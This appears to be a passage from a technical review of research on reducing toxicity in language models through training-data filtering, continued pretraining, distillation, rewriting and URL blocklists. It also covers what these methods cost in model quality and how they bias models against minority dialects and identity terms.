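The mildest filter, which removed 15% of the documents, produced most of the benefit, lowering the implied rate of toxic continuations on nontoxic prompts from 2.3% to 1.3%. Removing another 28% of the documents lowered the rate to 0.9%, and removing a further 35% lowered it to 0.7%. Without a prompt, the model with the 0.1 threshold did slightly worse than the one with the 0.2 threshold, which may be chance variation between training runs.

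Even the mildest filter, with a threshold of 0.2, removed mostly documents that did not count as toxic. It removed about 54 million C4 documents, but only about 2.2 million score 0.5 or more, the level that counts as toxic, or roughly one in 25 of those removed. At the 0.05 threshold, the share was about one in 130. Some of the removed documents that scored below 0.5 were probably worth removing anyway, such as a long page of polite comments with a few abusive ones. But Welbl and colleagues point out that content moderators would use thresholds of 0.7 to 0.9, and that Jigsaw's efforts to reduce bias in Perspective concentrate on that range. Filters with thresholds of 0.05 or 0.2 may not benefit from those efforts.

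Welbl and colleagues used Perspective both to filter the training text and to score the output, so part of the improvement may reflect Perspective's errors. But the test's short continuations made the filter look weaker. When they had the models generate up to 100 tokens and cut the text at the end of a sentence, the strictest filter lowered the toxicity probability on nontoxic prompts from 0.37 to 0.04. This was a 91% fall, compared with 68% in the usual 20-token test. Some of the toxicity measured after filtering in the shorter test may therefore have come from harmless words cut short.

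### Filtering the output instead

For the output filter, Welbl and colleagues trained a separate classifier on Civil Comments, the collection of labelled news comments that Xu and colleagues also used. The language model wrote up to four continuations, and the filter returned the first one that scored below 0.01. If none did, it returned the continuation with the lowest score.

With this filter, the model trained on unchanged C4 had a toxicity probability of 0.05 on nontoxic prompts and 0.31 on toxic prompts, compared with 0.17 and 0.41 for the model trained on the least toxic 22% of C4. The filter can require generating up to four times as much text, but it lowered the toxicity score more than discarding 78% of the corpus and training again.

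There are still reasons to filter the corpus. Anyone who has the model's parameters can run the model without an output filter. Combining the two filters also reduced toxicity on toxic prompts to 0.08, far below the result of either filter alone.

The experiment also gives further reason to doubt PPLM. With 25 continuations per prompt, PPLM lowered the C4 model's toxicity probability on toxic prompts only from 0.87 to 0.76. It had the lowest toxicity in the 2020 comparison, but Gehman and colleagues sampled it only 10 times per prompt.

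### How people rated the same models

Welbl and colleagues then had people judge 300 continuations per method. At least three annotators from a pool of 49 read each continuation and decided whether it added to any toxicity in the prompt. High-scoring continuations had become rare, so the researchers deliberately included more of them and reweighted the answers to correct for this.

Average human ratings improved along with Perspective's scores, and methods with lower scores generally had better ratings, so the reduction in toxicity was real. But among continuations that scored above 0.75, annotators found far fewer toxic than the scores implied, and the gap grew as the researchers made detoxification stronger or combined several methods. After strong detoxification, most of the texts that Perspective rated as very probably toxic were false alarms, including a description of a beer (0.90)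 and an advertisement for double bass and bassoon lessons (0.95).

The share of flagged texts that are false alarms would rise after detoxification even if Perspective made the same number of mistakes as before. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 continuations are toxic, and that Perspective flags all 20 along with 5 harmless ones. Then 5 of the 25 flagged texts are false alarms. If detoxification removes 18 of the toxic continuations and the 5 mistakes remain, 5 of the 7 flagged texts are false alarms. Below a certain level, a lower score is therefore weak evidence that the model has improved.

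The correlation between human ratings and Perspective's scores fell from 0.49 for the unfiltered model to 0.30 with the strictest corpus filter and 0.17 when the output filter was added. These figures are rough. Only three continuations scored 0.75 or more when the corpus filter, output filter and PPLM were combined, and the annotators agreed only moderately with one another, partly because their instructions left open whether a neutral crime report or a quotation of abuse counts as toxic.

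Many of the false alarms mentioned social groups. The word "gay" appeared in 0.7% of the unfiltered model's continuations and in 4.1% of those scoring above 0.5. For the model with the strictest corpus filter, it appeared in 30.2% of the continuations scoring above 0.5. One of the researchers read 50 such continuations and judged 34% toxic, 32% harmless and 34% unclear.

The share of flagged text that contains "gay" can rise even if the model writes about gay people no more often than before, because filtering makes other high-scoring text, such as swearing, rarer. But once the share is nearly a third, developers have a bad incentive to make the model avoid the word, since that could lower the score further.

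### What filtering cost the models

The strictest filter made the model worse at predicting harmless text as well as toxic text. On C4 documents with toxicity scores below 0.1, the loss (the average of −log p) rose by 0.17, which raises perplexity by about 19%. On documents that scored 0.5 or more, it rose by 0.9, which multiplies perplexity by about 2.5. The second increase is intended, because a detoxified model should assign toxic text a low probability. Overall, Welbl and colleagues found that the filtered model predicted C4 about as well as a model less than a third of its size (417 million parameters) trained on all of C4.

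The loss was larger on LAMBADA, which tests whether a model can predict the last word of a story passage. Accuracy fell from 50.1% to 48.5% at a threshold of 0.2, then to 43.9% and finally 34.9% as the threshold dropped to 0.05. The 417-million-parameter model scored 41.9%. The mildest filter again seems to offer the best trade-off, since it nearly halved the rate of toxic continuations and lowered LAMBADA accuracy by 1.6 points.

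Some of the damage may come simply from having less text. Welbl and colleagues saw no sign of overfitting on the smaller corpora, but they did not train a model on a random 22% of C4 for comparison. *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* (2026) describes such a control for small models. Removing the 3.39% of sentences that were toxic or hateful slightly harmed performance, and so did removing the same number of nontoxic sentences, but only removing the toxic or hateful ones greatly reduced the models' measured bias. The experiment did not measure toxic output, but it suggests that filtering helps because of what it removes and harms performance because less text remains.

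Annotators rated the filtered models' text as almost as grammatical, comprehensible and consistent with the prompt as the unfiltered model's. Such ratings may not reflect a change of subject. Given a prompt about what would become of "the 99%", the unfiltered model predicted that they would be the losers, while the model with the strictest filter wrote that they would be able to get the Apple Watch. *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023) reports that filtering C4 and another large corpus, the Pile, can also make a model worse at recognising toxicity.

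### Text about and by minorities

Welbl and colleagues measured how much filtering raised the loss on text about different groups, using Wikipedia sentences about actors and about Americans of four ethnic backgrounds. The unfiltered model predicted sentences about female and male actors almost equally well, with losses of 3.414 and 3.412. After filtering, the loss rose more on sentences about female actors.

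Among the ethnic groups, sentences about Hispanic Americans had the lowest loss before filtering, at 3.46, compared with 3.68 for European Americans. Filtering then raised the loss most for sentences about Hispanic Americans, creating a disadvantage that the original model did not have.

The dialect comparison used 10,000 tweets in African American English (AAE) and 10,000 in White-aligned English (WAE). The unfiltered model had a loss of 5.53 on AAE tweets and 4.77 on WAE tweets, so its perplexity was about twice as high on AAE. Filtering widened the gap, which may be because Perspective scored 27.9% of AAE tweets above 0.5, compared with 15.4% of WAE tweets.

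The filtered and unfiltered models both trained on C4, so a move from web text to news comments can't be the cause, as it could in Xu and colleagues' experiment. Filtering still changes the mix of subjects and styles within C4, but that change comes from the scores.

Loss can also understate the harm. Suppose that an output filter lets through an unwanted text with probability ε, and that the text has n tokens. Welbl and colleagues prove that the filter raises the loss per token by at most

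−(1/n) ln ε.

If an output filter rejected all but one in 100 million texts about women, the model would almost never write about women, yet its loss on a 100-token text about a woman would rise by no more than 0.18 per token. The strictest corpus filter raised loss on harmless documents by about the same amount. The proof of this limit covers output filters, but the researchers warn that a small rise in loss can hide the same kind of bias after corpus filtering.

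Perspective scored continuations of AAE prompts as more toxic than those of WAE prompts, both before and after filtering. The strictest filter lowered the toxicity probability from 0.72 to 0.22 on AAE prompts and from 0.59 to 0.14 on WAE prompts. Human annotators saw no clear difference between the dialects. Their average toxicity ratings were 0.11 for AAE and 0.10 for WAE with the unfiltered model, and 0.02 and 0.04 with the filtered model. They rated only 100 continuations per group, too few to reveal a small difference, but their ratings suggest that much of the gap in the scores came from Perspective itself.

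### A word list tested on its own

*Toxicity of the Commons* (2024) notes that research on how corpus filters affect models is limited. Direct tests of word lists are especially rare. In *Mitigating harm in language models with conditional-likelihood filtration* (2021), Ngo, Raterink and colleagues at the language-model company Cohere trained 355-million-parameter models on filtered and unfiltered versions of a 366 GB corpus. They adapted their word list from one at Carnegie Mellon University, leaving out plain identity words such as "Asian".

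The word list lowered maximum toxicity from 0.93 to 0.88, and applying a second filter afterward lowered it to 0.78. For the second filter, the researchers wrote hateful sentences and used a larger language model to calculate how likely each sentence was to follow each document. They removed the documents that a hateful sentence was most likely to follow. This filter can catch a hostile page that contains no listed word, but it still removed nearly nine harmless documents for each harmful one.

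The word list's small effect may understate what such lists can do. The corpus included C4, from which Google had already removed every page with a word on Shutterstock's list, so the new list had less to find. The measure also leaves little room to show improvement. Values near 0.9 are far above the usual expected maximum over 25 continuations, so each maximum probably covers many more continuations, and even a model that is rarely toxic will produce something toxic if it generates enough of them.

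The word blocklist reduced accuracy on LAMBADA from 68.0% to 62.2%, but the model trained with both filters reached 67.5%. The higher score is surprising because the second filter removed at most another 3.7% of the text. Ngo and colleagues conclude that this filter improved the quality of the corpus. The difference could also be due to chance variation between training runs, which would make the fall from 0.93 to 0.88 less certain too.

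A smaller experiment suggests that filtering with the word list makes models somewhat less accurate. With 128-million-parameter models, it lowered LAMBADA accuracy from 49.0% to 46.2%. The difference remained when the researchers dropped test passages that contained listed words, so the filtered model was also worse at predicting other words.

Ngo and colleagues also compared filtering before training with continued pretraining. They took the model trained on word-filtered text and trained it for another 30,000 steps on the text left by both filters. Its maximum toxicity fell to 0.80, almost as low as the 0.78 of the model trained on that text from the start, and the extra training took much less compute than starting again. The continued model's LAMBADA accuracy stayed at 61.9%.

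### The C4 list against a toxicity classifier

In *IF-GUIDE*, Coalson, Bae and colleagues (2025) tested the blocklist that Google used for C4 as a baseline for their own method. Their result is the most direct evidence of what this list does as a corpus filter. They trained three sizes of Pythia, an open family of language models, and one model with the design of Meta's Llama-3.2-1B. They trained each model from scratch, with four passes over a billion tokens of OpenWebText.

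In one version of the corpus, the researchers removed every example that contained a listed word. In another, they removed every example that scored above 0.25 on Detoxify, an open toxicity classifier. They replaced the removed examples with clean text, so all models trained on the same amount of text. The table shows the toxicity probability over 25 continuations.

| Model | Toxic prompts: unfiltered | Word list | Classifier | Nontoxic prompts: unfiltered | Word list | Classifier |
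|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 0.801 | 0.551 | 0.432 | 0.319 | 0.229 | 0.176 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.817 | 0.600 | 0.472 | 0.333 | 0.247 | 0.197 |
| Pythia-1B | 0.848 | 0.637 | 0.513 | 0.335 | 0.260 | 0.201 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.832 | 0.605 | 0.500 | 0.353 | 0.240 | 0.200 |

If all prompts carry the same risk, the word list cut the rate of toxic continuations by 45% to 50% on toxic prompts and by 26% to 37% on nontoxic ones. The classifier cut it by 60% to 64% on toxic prompts and by 45% to 49% on nontoxic ones. The classifier works better, but the word list also makes models less toxic, which nobody designed it to do. The order was the same on two other sets of prompts, one of adversarial questions and one of Wikipedia sentences about social groups.

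The list worked much better here than when Gehman and colleagues used it to ban words from GPT-2's output. By the same conversion, the ban cut the rate by about 21% on toxic prompts and 14% on nontoxic ones. The two studies used different models and classifiers, but a larger drop from filtering makes sense because a corpus filter also removes the text around a listed word.

Detoxify was used both to filter the classifier's version of the corpus and to score the continuations, which gave classifier filtering an advantage. Coalson and colleagues chose this setup deliberately, to show classifier filtering at its best. They also scored the continuations with an independent classifier, ToxiGen-RoBERTa, which is better at recognising hostility without swear words. Classifier filtering still led on this second measure, but by less. Over all prompts, the word list achieved 61% to 70% of the classifier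 filter's reduction in toxicity probability when measured with Detoxify, and 67% to 77% when measured with ToxiGen-RoBERTa.

The choice of corpus may make both filters look more effective than they are. The prompts in RealToxicityPrompts are the first halves of sentences from OpenWebText, and a billion tokens is roughly a tenth of that corpus. Unless the researchers excluded the source documents, only the unfiltered models were trained on the original endings of some toxic sentences. This could affect only about a tenth of the prompts, so it can't explain the whole reduction in toxicity.

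Neither filter seemed to hurt the models' performance much. Perplexity on held-out text improved slightly, and LAMBADA accuracy fell by 0.5 to 1.8 percentage points. But the researchers took both measurements only on text that Detoxify scored below 0.25. This excluded much of the text the filters were most likely to have affected, including harmless writing that Detoxify misjudges as toxic. They did not measure how well the models predicted African American English or text about minorities.

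Coalson and colleagues' method leaves the documents in place. It estimates how much each training token contributes to toxic output, selects up to 2% of all tokens, and penalises them during training so that the model is less likely to produce them. In Pythia-410M, skipping the selected tokens without penalising them gave a toxicity probability of about 0.26 over all prompts, compared with 0.334 when whole examples were removed with Detoxify. With the penalty, the toxicity probability fell to 0.085, while perplexity rose from 20.8 to 21.9. In Pythia-1B, the penalty raised perplexity more, from 18.7 to 22.2.

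## Larger models and machine-made nontoxic text, 2022 to 2026

Retraining a model on a filtered corpus costs more the larger the model is, so developers of large models have the most to gain from continued pretraining on nontoxic text. But Gehman and colleagues had tried the method only on the smallest GPT-2, and later results for GPT-2 Large suggested that it might work less well on larger models. In *Exploring the Limits of Domain-Adaptive Training for Detoxifying Large-Scale Language Models*, Wang, Ping and colleagues (2022), a team mostly from the chip maker NVIDIA, tested it on five models with 126 million to 530 billion parameters.

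All five models had GPT-3-like designs and were trained on the same English corpus. Before detoxification, they were almost equally toxic. On nontoxic prompts, the toxicity probability was 0.48 for the smallest model and 0.51 for the largest, which has about 4,200 times as many parameters. Wang and colleagues conclude that toxicity comes from the training text, not model size. Their evidence is better than the evidence from earlier comparisons of GPT-2 with GPT-3 because they kept the corpus fixed.

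### Letting the model write its own training text

Wang and colleagues first repeated the 2020 method with about 150,000 web documents. They then tried text that the models had written themselves. The version that worked best has four steps:

1. The model writes 100,000 documents without a prompt.
2. Perspective scores them. The researchers keep the least toxic 25,000 and cut each one in half.
3. The model receives each first half as a prompt and writes four new continuations of up to 1,000 tokens, which makes 100,000 texts.
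4. Perspective scores these texts, and the model trains for three passes on the less toxic half.

The table shows the toxicity probability on nontoxic prompts and the perplexity on held-out text from the models' original corpus.

| Parameters | Toxicity: unchanged | After web text | After own text | Perplexity: unchanged | After web text | After own text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 126 million | 0.48 | 0.28 | 0.19 | 17.76 | 17.97 | 19.55 |
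| 357 million | 0.49 | 0.33 | 0.24 | 13.18 | 13.33 | 14.39 |
| 1.3 billion | 0.51 | 0.33 | 0.26 | 10.18 | 10.40 | 11.19 |
| 8.3 billion | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.28 | 7.86 | 8.12 | 8.91 |
| 530 billion | 0.51 | 0.39 | 0.32 | 6.27 | 7.32 | 7.86 |

Training on the models' own text reduced toxicity more than training on web text at every model size, but both methods worked less well on larger models. Assuming all prompts carry the same risk, web text cut the rate of toxic continuations by about 49% in the smallest model and 30% in the largest, while the models' own text cut it by about 67% and 46%. On toxic prompts, the largest model's toxicity probability fell only from 0.88 to 0.80 after training on its own text.

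The training settings may partly explain the weak result at 530 billion parameters. Wang and colleagues used half the learning rate for that model, so each training step changed it less. But the four smaller models shared one learning rate, and their toxicity reduction from web text still shrank from about 49% to 38% as model size increased.

### Why a model's own text works

Wang and colleagues' reasons are that the model's own text covers what it is most likely to write, and that training on this text reduces the mismatch between learning from human text and generating from text it wrote itself.

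The formula for the training step suggests a further reason. In text sampled from the model's own probabilities, each token comes next as often as the model predicts, so the increases and decreases in its score cancel out on average. Once Perspective has removed the more toxic half of the texts, toxic words appear less often than the model predicts, so training mainly lowers their scores. Training on web pages, by contrast, also shifts the model towards the pages' subjects and style.

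This cancellation is incomplete because the models sampled only from the most probable tokens, which together held 90% of the probability. Rare words outside that group never appeared, and training made them less likely, toxic or not. That may be why perplexity rose more with the models' own text than with web text.

Wang and colleagues stress that their method needs only a third as many documents, but the saving in tokens may be much smaller. Their 50,000 texts of up to 1,000 tokens each could hold as many as 50 million tokens, while Liu and colleagues counted 63 million in a similar selection of web documents.

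Training text with a lower toxicity score does not always produce a less toxic model. The selected web documents averaged 0.01 on Perspective and the 1.3-billion-parameter model's own text averaged 0.03, yet training on its own text reduced toxicity more. The researchers also had this model write all its text from one very harmless prompt. That text averaged 0.0004, but training on it lowered the toxicity probability over all prompts only from 0.59 to 0.52, while training on text from varied prompts lowered it to 0.37. Wang and colleagues attribute the difference to diversity, since varied text corrects the model in more contexts.

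Asking the model for polite text also worked worse than giving it no instructions. The prompt "The following text does not contain rude, disrespectful, and unreasonable languages" raised the toxicity probability of the model's text to 0.62. The words "rude" and "disrespectful" probably influenced the output more than the negation did.

### What the large models lost

Training on web text raised perplexity by 1% in the smallest model and 17% in the largest. Training on text the models generated themselves raised it by 10% and 25%, respectively. The largest model then had the same perplexity as the unchanged 8.3-billion-parameter model, which has 1/64 as many parameters.

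Accuracy on nine language tasks fell much less. The largest model's accuracy fell from 64.6% to 63.4% after training on nontoxic web text, and to 62.6% after training on nontoxic text it had generated itself. Both scores were still above the 60.0% of the unchanged 8.3-billion-parameter model. The four smaller models stayed within one percentage point of their original accuracy.

Doubling the amount of training text that the largest model wrote itself lowered its toxicity probability on nontoxic prompts from 0.32 to 0.31 and its accuracy to 62.0%. Training for five passes instead of three lowered the toxicity probability to 0.29 but raised perplexity to 9.63 and cut accuracy to 58.8%. Large models therefore need more training to lose the same amount of toxicity, and repeating the same text harms their performance.

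Human toxicity ratings fell less than Perspective scores. Annotators rated each model's most toxic continuations for 300 prompts. For the smallest model, the average rating fell from 0.42 to 0.36 after training on web text and to 0.32 after training on text it had generated itself. For the largest model, it fell from 0.42 to 0.40 with web text and to 0.38 with self-generated text. With 300 prompts, a drop of 0.02 could be chance, so the human ratings are weak evidence that web text detoxified the largest model at all.

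Filtering the output was about as effective as retraining. For the 1.3-billion-parameter model, using Perspective to choose among up to four continuations lowered the toxicity probability over all prompts from 0.59 to 0.39, close to the 0.37 achieved by training the model on text it had generated. Doing both lowered it to 0.21. Banning the words on Shutterstock's list lowered it only to 0.56, confirming that the list does little when applied to output.

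### Training only small added layers

Changing all 530 billion parameters takes a lot of computation and risks damaging what the model has learned. Wang and colleagues therefore also trained adapters, which are small layers inserted into the network. The original parameters stay fixed, and the new layers have almost no effect at first.

The researchers stopped training the adapters once toxicity was about as low as after full retraining, so that they could compare the two methods' effects on perplexity and accuracy. In the largest model, adapters trained on the model's own text gave a perplexity of 7.22 and an accuracy of 63.3%, compared with 7.86 and 62.6% for full retraining. With web text, perplexity was 6.69 with adapters and 7.32 with full retraining. Adapters had almost no benefit in the smaller model with 8.3 billion parameters.

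Prefix tuning, which trains a set of vectors placed before the input, did worse. In the 1.3-billion-parameter model, the toxicity probability was 0.48 or more with prefix tuning, compared with 0.45 with the best adapters and 0.43 with full retraining on the same web text.

### The plain method as a later baseline

Continued pretraining is now often a baseline for newer methods. In 2024, Li and colleagues compared it with DeStein, which shifts a model's internal activations, on GPT-2 Large, using prompts they had rescored with Perspective. Continued pretraining lowered the toxicity probability from 0.567 to 0.261 and raised the perplexity of the model's output from 27 to 47. DeStein lowered the toxicity probability to 0.061, with a perplexity of 38.

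The baseline competed with Li and colleagues' own method, so they had less reason to tune it carefully. It raised perplexity by 72%, far more than the 23% that Liu and colleagues measured for the same method on the same model. It also removed more toxicity than in Liu and colleagues' test, even though half of the prompts were toxic. Longer or more aggressive training could explain both results, but differences in the prompts and in Perspective's version could also contribute.

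Li and colleagues also tested the method on the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA-2, using LoRA, which trains small matrices added to the model's existing ones. The toxicity probability fell only from 0.56 to 0.44. The implied rate fell by about 29%, similar to the result for NVIDIA's largest model with web text, though using LoRA may partly explain why the reduction was small.

### Distilling a short text from one model

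In *UniDetox*, Lu, Isonuma and colleagues (2025) replaced the thousands of training documents with 640 short texts. They wanted a text that could detoxify any model without being adapted to it. The procedure works as follows:

1. The researchers train a copy of GPT-2 XL, the largest GPT-2, on 25,150 examples of hate speech about gender, sexual orientation, race and religion.
2. The original and the toxic copy each calculate the probability of every possible next token. The software discards tokens that the original considers less than a tenth as likely as its top choice.
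3. It samples from the remaining tokens in proportion to the original's probability divided by the toxic copy's, and repeats this until it has 640 texts of up to 256 tokens.
4. The researchers train other models on these texts.

Suppose that after "she is full of" the original model gives "energy" a 2% chance and a swear word 5%, while the toxic copy gives them 1% and 20%. Dividing the original's chances by the copy's gives 2 for "energy" and 0.25 for the swear word, so the software picks "energy" eight times as often, although the original alone would pick the swear word more often.

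Lu and colleagues also explain why training on such text should reduce toxicity. Let Δ be the difference in parameters between the toxic copy and the original. If Δ is small, a text x has

log p_original(x) − log p_toxic(x) ≈ −Δ · ∇log p_original(x).

A training step on x moves the original model in the direction of the gradient ∇log p_original(x). When the left side is large, that direction points away from the toxic copy. The argument covers only the model that produced the text, so experiments are needed to find out whether the text also works on models with other designs.

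Lu and colleagues tested this on OPT, Falcon and LLaMA-2 with prompts from ToxiGen, a collection of statements about social groups, and scored the output with Detoxify. The table gives results for the groups that the hate speech had covered. Variety is the number of distinct word pairs in the 25 continuations divided by their length. MMLU is a multiple-choice test on which guessing scores 25%.

| Model | Toxicity probability | Variety | Output perplexity | MMLU accuracy |
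|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-6.7B | 0.78 to 0.28 | 0.41 to 0.27 | 17.3 to 10.6 | 34.4% to 30.2% |
| Falcon-7B | 0.60 to 0.33 | 0.43 to 0.23 | 10.7 to 7.9 | 39.3% to 34.0% |
| LLaMA-2-7B | 0.58 to 0.29 | 0.42 to 0.24 | 8.6 to 7.7 | 41.7% to 36.3% |

The large reductions came with large side effects. The models lost between a third and nearly half of their MMLU accuracy above chance. Their output also became more repetitive, which explains how perplexity could fall. Each model trained on eight texts per step for 3,000 steps, which amounts to about 38 passes through the 640 texts.

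Repetition also lowers the toxicity probability, because 25 similar continuations give a model fewer chances to write something toxic than 25 varied ones. If LLaMA-2's continuations after training were only as varied as 14 independent ones, its toxicity probability would fall from 0.58 to about 0.38 without the average continuation becoming any less toxic. The measured value was 0.29, so repetition may explain much of the improvement, but probably not all of it.

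As a control, Lu and colleagues also trained the models on ordinary GPT-2 text, produced without the toxic copy. This lowered Falcon's toxicity probability from 0.60 to 0.46, while the distilled text lowered it to 0.42 at the same learning rate. LLaMA-2's probability was 0.57 with the ordinary text and 0.55 with the distilled text. The results in the table come from a learning rate five times as high, for which there was no such control, so it is unclear how much the toxic copy contributed to them.

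Training on the distilled text at the lower learning rate raised the toxicity probability of LLaMA-2's chat version from 0.39 to 0.44. Meta had already trained this version to avoid harmful answers, and the extra training may have weakened that safety training.

### Rewriting toxic passages

Filtering deletes the useful parts of a document along with the toxic ones. In *Detoxification for LLM*, Shao, Wang and colleagues (2026) propose rewriting toxic passages to preserve the rest of their content.

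They train a small version of Qwen2.5, an open language model, on hate speech. A second Qwen2.5 model then receives each toxic passage with an instruction to rewrite it without toxicity. At every token, the software compares the two models' probabilities and converts their disagreement δ into a strength

α = ln(1 + δ) / (1 + ln(1 + δ)),

which lies between 0 and 1. It then lowers the scores of the tokens that the toxic model favours most compared with the rewriting model. A higher α means that it lowers more tokens, and lowers each one further. Where the models agree, the rewriting proceeds almost undisturbed.

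The software produces several rewrites at different levels of randomness and keeps the one with the highest value of

λ(1 − t) + (1 − λ)s,

where t is the rewrite's toxicity according to Detoxify, s measures how close its meaning is to the original's, and λ sets the balance between them.

Shao and colleagues trained GPT-2 XL, LLaMA-2-7B, OPT-6.7B and Falcon-7B on the rewritten text. For GPT-2 XL, the toxicity probability fell from 0.42 to 0.18 and the expected maximum toxicity from 0.43 to 0.20. They report that their method also beat the alternatives on the other three models.

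The researchers rewrote a collection of hate speech and trained finished models further on the rewritten text, which is another form of continued pretraining on nontoxic text. They present rewriting as a way to clean a pretraining corpus, but testing that would require training a model from scratch on a rewritten corpus. They also used Detoxify both to choose the rewrites and to score the models, so some of the improvement may reflect Detoxify's errors.

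Keeping a passage's meaning makes sense when the passage is good car repair advice with swearing in it. It is harder to justify for hate speech, which is often harmful because of what it means. A polite rewrite of the claim that a group ruins every town it moves into could score low on toxicity and high on similarity to the original, and still be hostile.

### Comparing the methods

The table compares the data and work that each method needs. The toxicity probabilities come from different tests.

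| Method | Training text | Main work before training | Toxicity probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least toxic web text | About 150,000 documents | Scoring 7.5 million documents | 0.59 to 0.43 (1.3 billion parameters) |
| Model's own text | 50,000 documents | Generating and scoring 200,000 texts | 0.59 to 0.37 (same model) |
| UniDetox | 640 short texts | Training a toxic copy and generating the texts | 0.58 to 0.29 (LLaMA-2-7B) |
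| Rewriting | Rewritten hate speech | Training a toxic model and rewriting each passage several times | 0.42 to 0.18 (GPT-2 XL) |

UniDetox needs the least data and probably the least computing time. Lu and colleagues used a single graphics card for about 4.4 hours, including the time to train the toxic copy. The studies of the other methods do not report computing use in a common measure.

Toxicity can be firmly compared only between web text and the model's own text, because Wang and colleagues tested both on the same models and prompts. UniDetox and rewriting can be compared only roughly, on GPT-2 XL. The starting values Shao and colleagues report are close to those Lu and colleagues measured on prompts about disabled people, whom the hate speech used for training did not cover. If both results refer to such prompts, UniDetox reached 0.25 and rewriting 0.18.

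Comparisons between these two pairs mean little, because the prompts and classifiers differ. Lu and colleagues found that the unchanged LLaMA-2's output had a toxicity probability of 0.58 when scored with Detoxify and 0.42 when scored with Perspective. That difference is as large as the effect of web text on the 1.3-billion-parameter model.

Fluency is even harder to compare, because Wang et al. measured perplexity on human text, while Li et al. and Lu et al. measured it on the models' own output. Repetitive output has low perplexity, so UniDetox's lower perplexity is no evidence that it preserves fluency better than continued pretraining on web text.

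### Text about minorities

Wang and colleagues repeated Welbl and colleagues' test, which uses Wikipedia sentences about different groups, on their own 1.3-billion-parameter model. After the model was trained on its own text, its perplexity rose by 9% to 10% for every group, about as much as on general text. They single out Hispanic Americans, for whom perplexity rose by the most points, but perplexity for that group was also the highest before this training. The sentences are in standard English, so the test does not show whether the model got worse at African American English. A model that rarely writes the dialect would produce few examples to train on, and filtering with Perspective would probably remove many of those.

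UniDetox and rewriting could affect identity mentions in another way, by making group names rarer along with insults. Both methods steer away from words favoured by a model trained on hate speech, and hate speech often names the groups it attacks. UniDetox's distilled texts share less vocabulary with the hate speech than ordinary GPT-2 text does (22.7% of distinct words compared with 26.4%), but Lu and colleagues don't report which words disappeared.

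Shao and colleagues prefer rewrites that stay close in meaning to the original text, which may help to keep group names in place. They evaluate toxicity, language modelling and performance on MMLU, none of which measures how well a model handles dialect or harmless mentions of identity groups.

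## What replaced the word list and whose text the replacements remove, 2022 to 2026

Since 2022, several teams building large open web corpora have dropped C4's word list. Most check a page's web address instead of its words, and one trained small classifiers to find hateful and sexual sentences.

| Corpus | What the builders check | What they do with a match |
|---|---|---|
| OSCAR 22.01 (2022) | The address, against a list of about 3.7 million adult entries | Keep the page and label it |
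| RefinedWeb (2023) | The address, against 4.6 million domains and a list of words | Delete the page |
| Dolma (2024) | Each sentence, with two classifiers | Delete the sentence |
| FineWeb (2024) | The address, against a blocklist of adult sites | Delete the page |
| FineWeb2 (2025) | The address, as for FineWeb | Delete the page |

*The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (2023) filters out toxic pages by their web address instead of using a word list or a classifier. It rejects word lists because Dodge and colleagues (2021) found that C4's list removed legal and medical pages, and it rejects classifiers because Welbl and colleagues (2021) found evidence that they remove too much text from minorities.

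Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024) describe in *The FineWeb Datasets* a 15-trillion-token English corpus they built at the company Hugging Face. One of them, Colin Raffel, had led the work on C4. They removed adult sites by address, then tried C4's rules, including those on punctuation, short pages and curly brackets, on the crawl from which C4 came. They don't describe testing the word list. Even so, models trained on the resulting text matched models trained on C4 on HellaSwag, a test of choosing a sensible ending for a short passage. The word list therefore seems to have added nothing to C4's good results on that test, which doesn't measure toxicity.

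*FineWeb2* (2025) extends the corpus to other languages, starting from the roughly 60% of crawled text that FineWeb's language check had not accepted as English. The builders had already applied the address blocklist to all of this text. Unlike a word list, an address list doesn't need a separate version for each language. Most of mC4's languages had no word list. An address list can still cover some languages better than others if its compilers know more about English-language sites.

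C4 remains in use. Dolma's builders added it to their own web text, as Meta had done for LLaMA and Llama 2. The C4 portion still lacks the pages that the word list removed, but the rest of the web text can contain listed words, so the combined training data doesn't share C4's near-total lack of them.

Much less is known about commercial models. *What Are They Filtering Out?* (Stranisci and Hardmeier, 2025) surveyed 55 technical reports on language models and found that developers had become less open about filtering. For example, it found no mention of filtering for harmful text in the reports on Claude, DeepSeek-V3 and Grok-2. Google's report on Gemma mentioned heuristics and classifiers without giving enough detail to reproduce them.

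### How an address list decides

Software that filters by address looks up a page's domain in a list without reading the page, so a medical page that uses the word "sex" survives as long as its site is not listed. RefinedWeb also scored the words in each address to catch sites missing from its domain list. This brings back a word list, but applies it only to the address instead of the whole page.

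Blocklisting a domain removes every page on it, whatever the page is about, but a hateful comment on an ordinary news site remains. The lists in the table mainly target pornography, so they cannot replace a toxicity filter.

Abadji, Ortiz Suarez and colleagues (2022), in *Towards a Cleaner Document-Oriented Multilingual Crawled Corpus*, checked how well such a list works. For OSCAR 22.01, they used a French collection of blocklists that schools use to restrict internet access. People and automated programs add entries to the collection, and its maintainer updates it two or three times a week. Abadji and colleagues labelled matching pages as adult instead of deleting them, so users of the corpus can decide what to do with them.

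In a French sample of 52 million pages, 32,870, or about one in 1,600, received the label. The researchers read the first 100 of these and found 77 with explicit sexual content. Two of the other 23 came from LGBTQ websites. Most of the remaining errors came from sites that were wrongly on the list, perhaps because pornographic sites had once used their addresses.

By this count, the address list is more precise than C4's word list, since fewer than a third of the documents the word list removed belonged to sexual groups. The comparison is rough because the languages and judging methods differ and the first 100 pages are not a random sample.

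The address list can also remove a whole community's site. Abadji and colleagues found that 1,063 of the pages labelled as adult, or 3.2%, came from tetu.com, a French LGBTQ site. A word list would have kept any of the site's articles that contained no listed word. The address list probably also missed much pornography, because an earlier study had found a larger share of adult content in a previous version of OSCAR.

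### How a light classifier decides

*Dolma* (2024) describes an open corpus of three trillion tokens. Its builders trained two classifiers on comments that Jigsaw had published with toxicity labels, one for hate and one for sexual or other "not safe for work" content. They used fastText, a simple classifier that runs quickly on ordinary processors.

FastText learns a vector for each word and for short sequences of words, averages the vectors in a text, and computes a probability from the average. With two possible labels, the calculation amounts to

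log [p / (1 − p)] = (s₁ + s₂ + … + sₙ) / n,

where p is the probability of the unwanted label and each s is the contribution of one word or sequence. Suppose that a swear word contributes +30 and every other word −3. In a five-word sentence, the average is 3.6 and p is 0.97. In a 20-word sentence with the same swear word, the average is −1.35 and p is 0.21.

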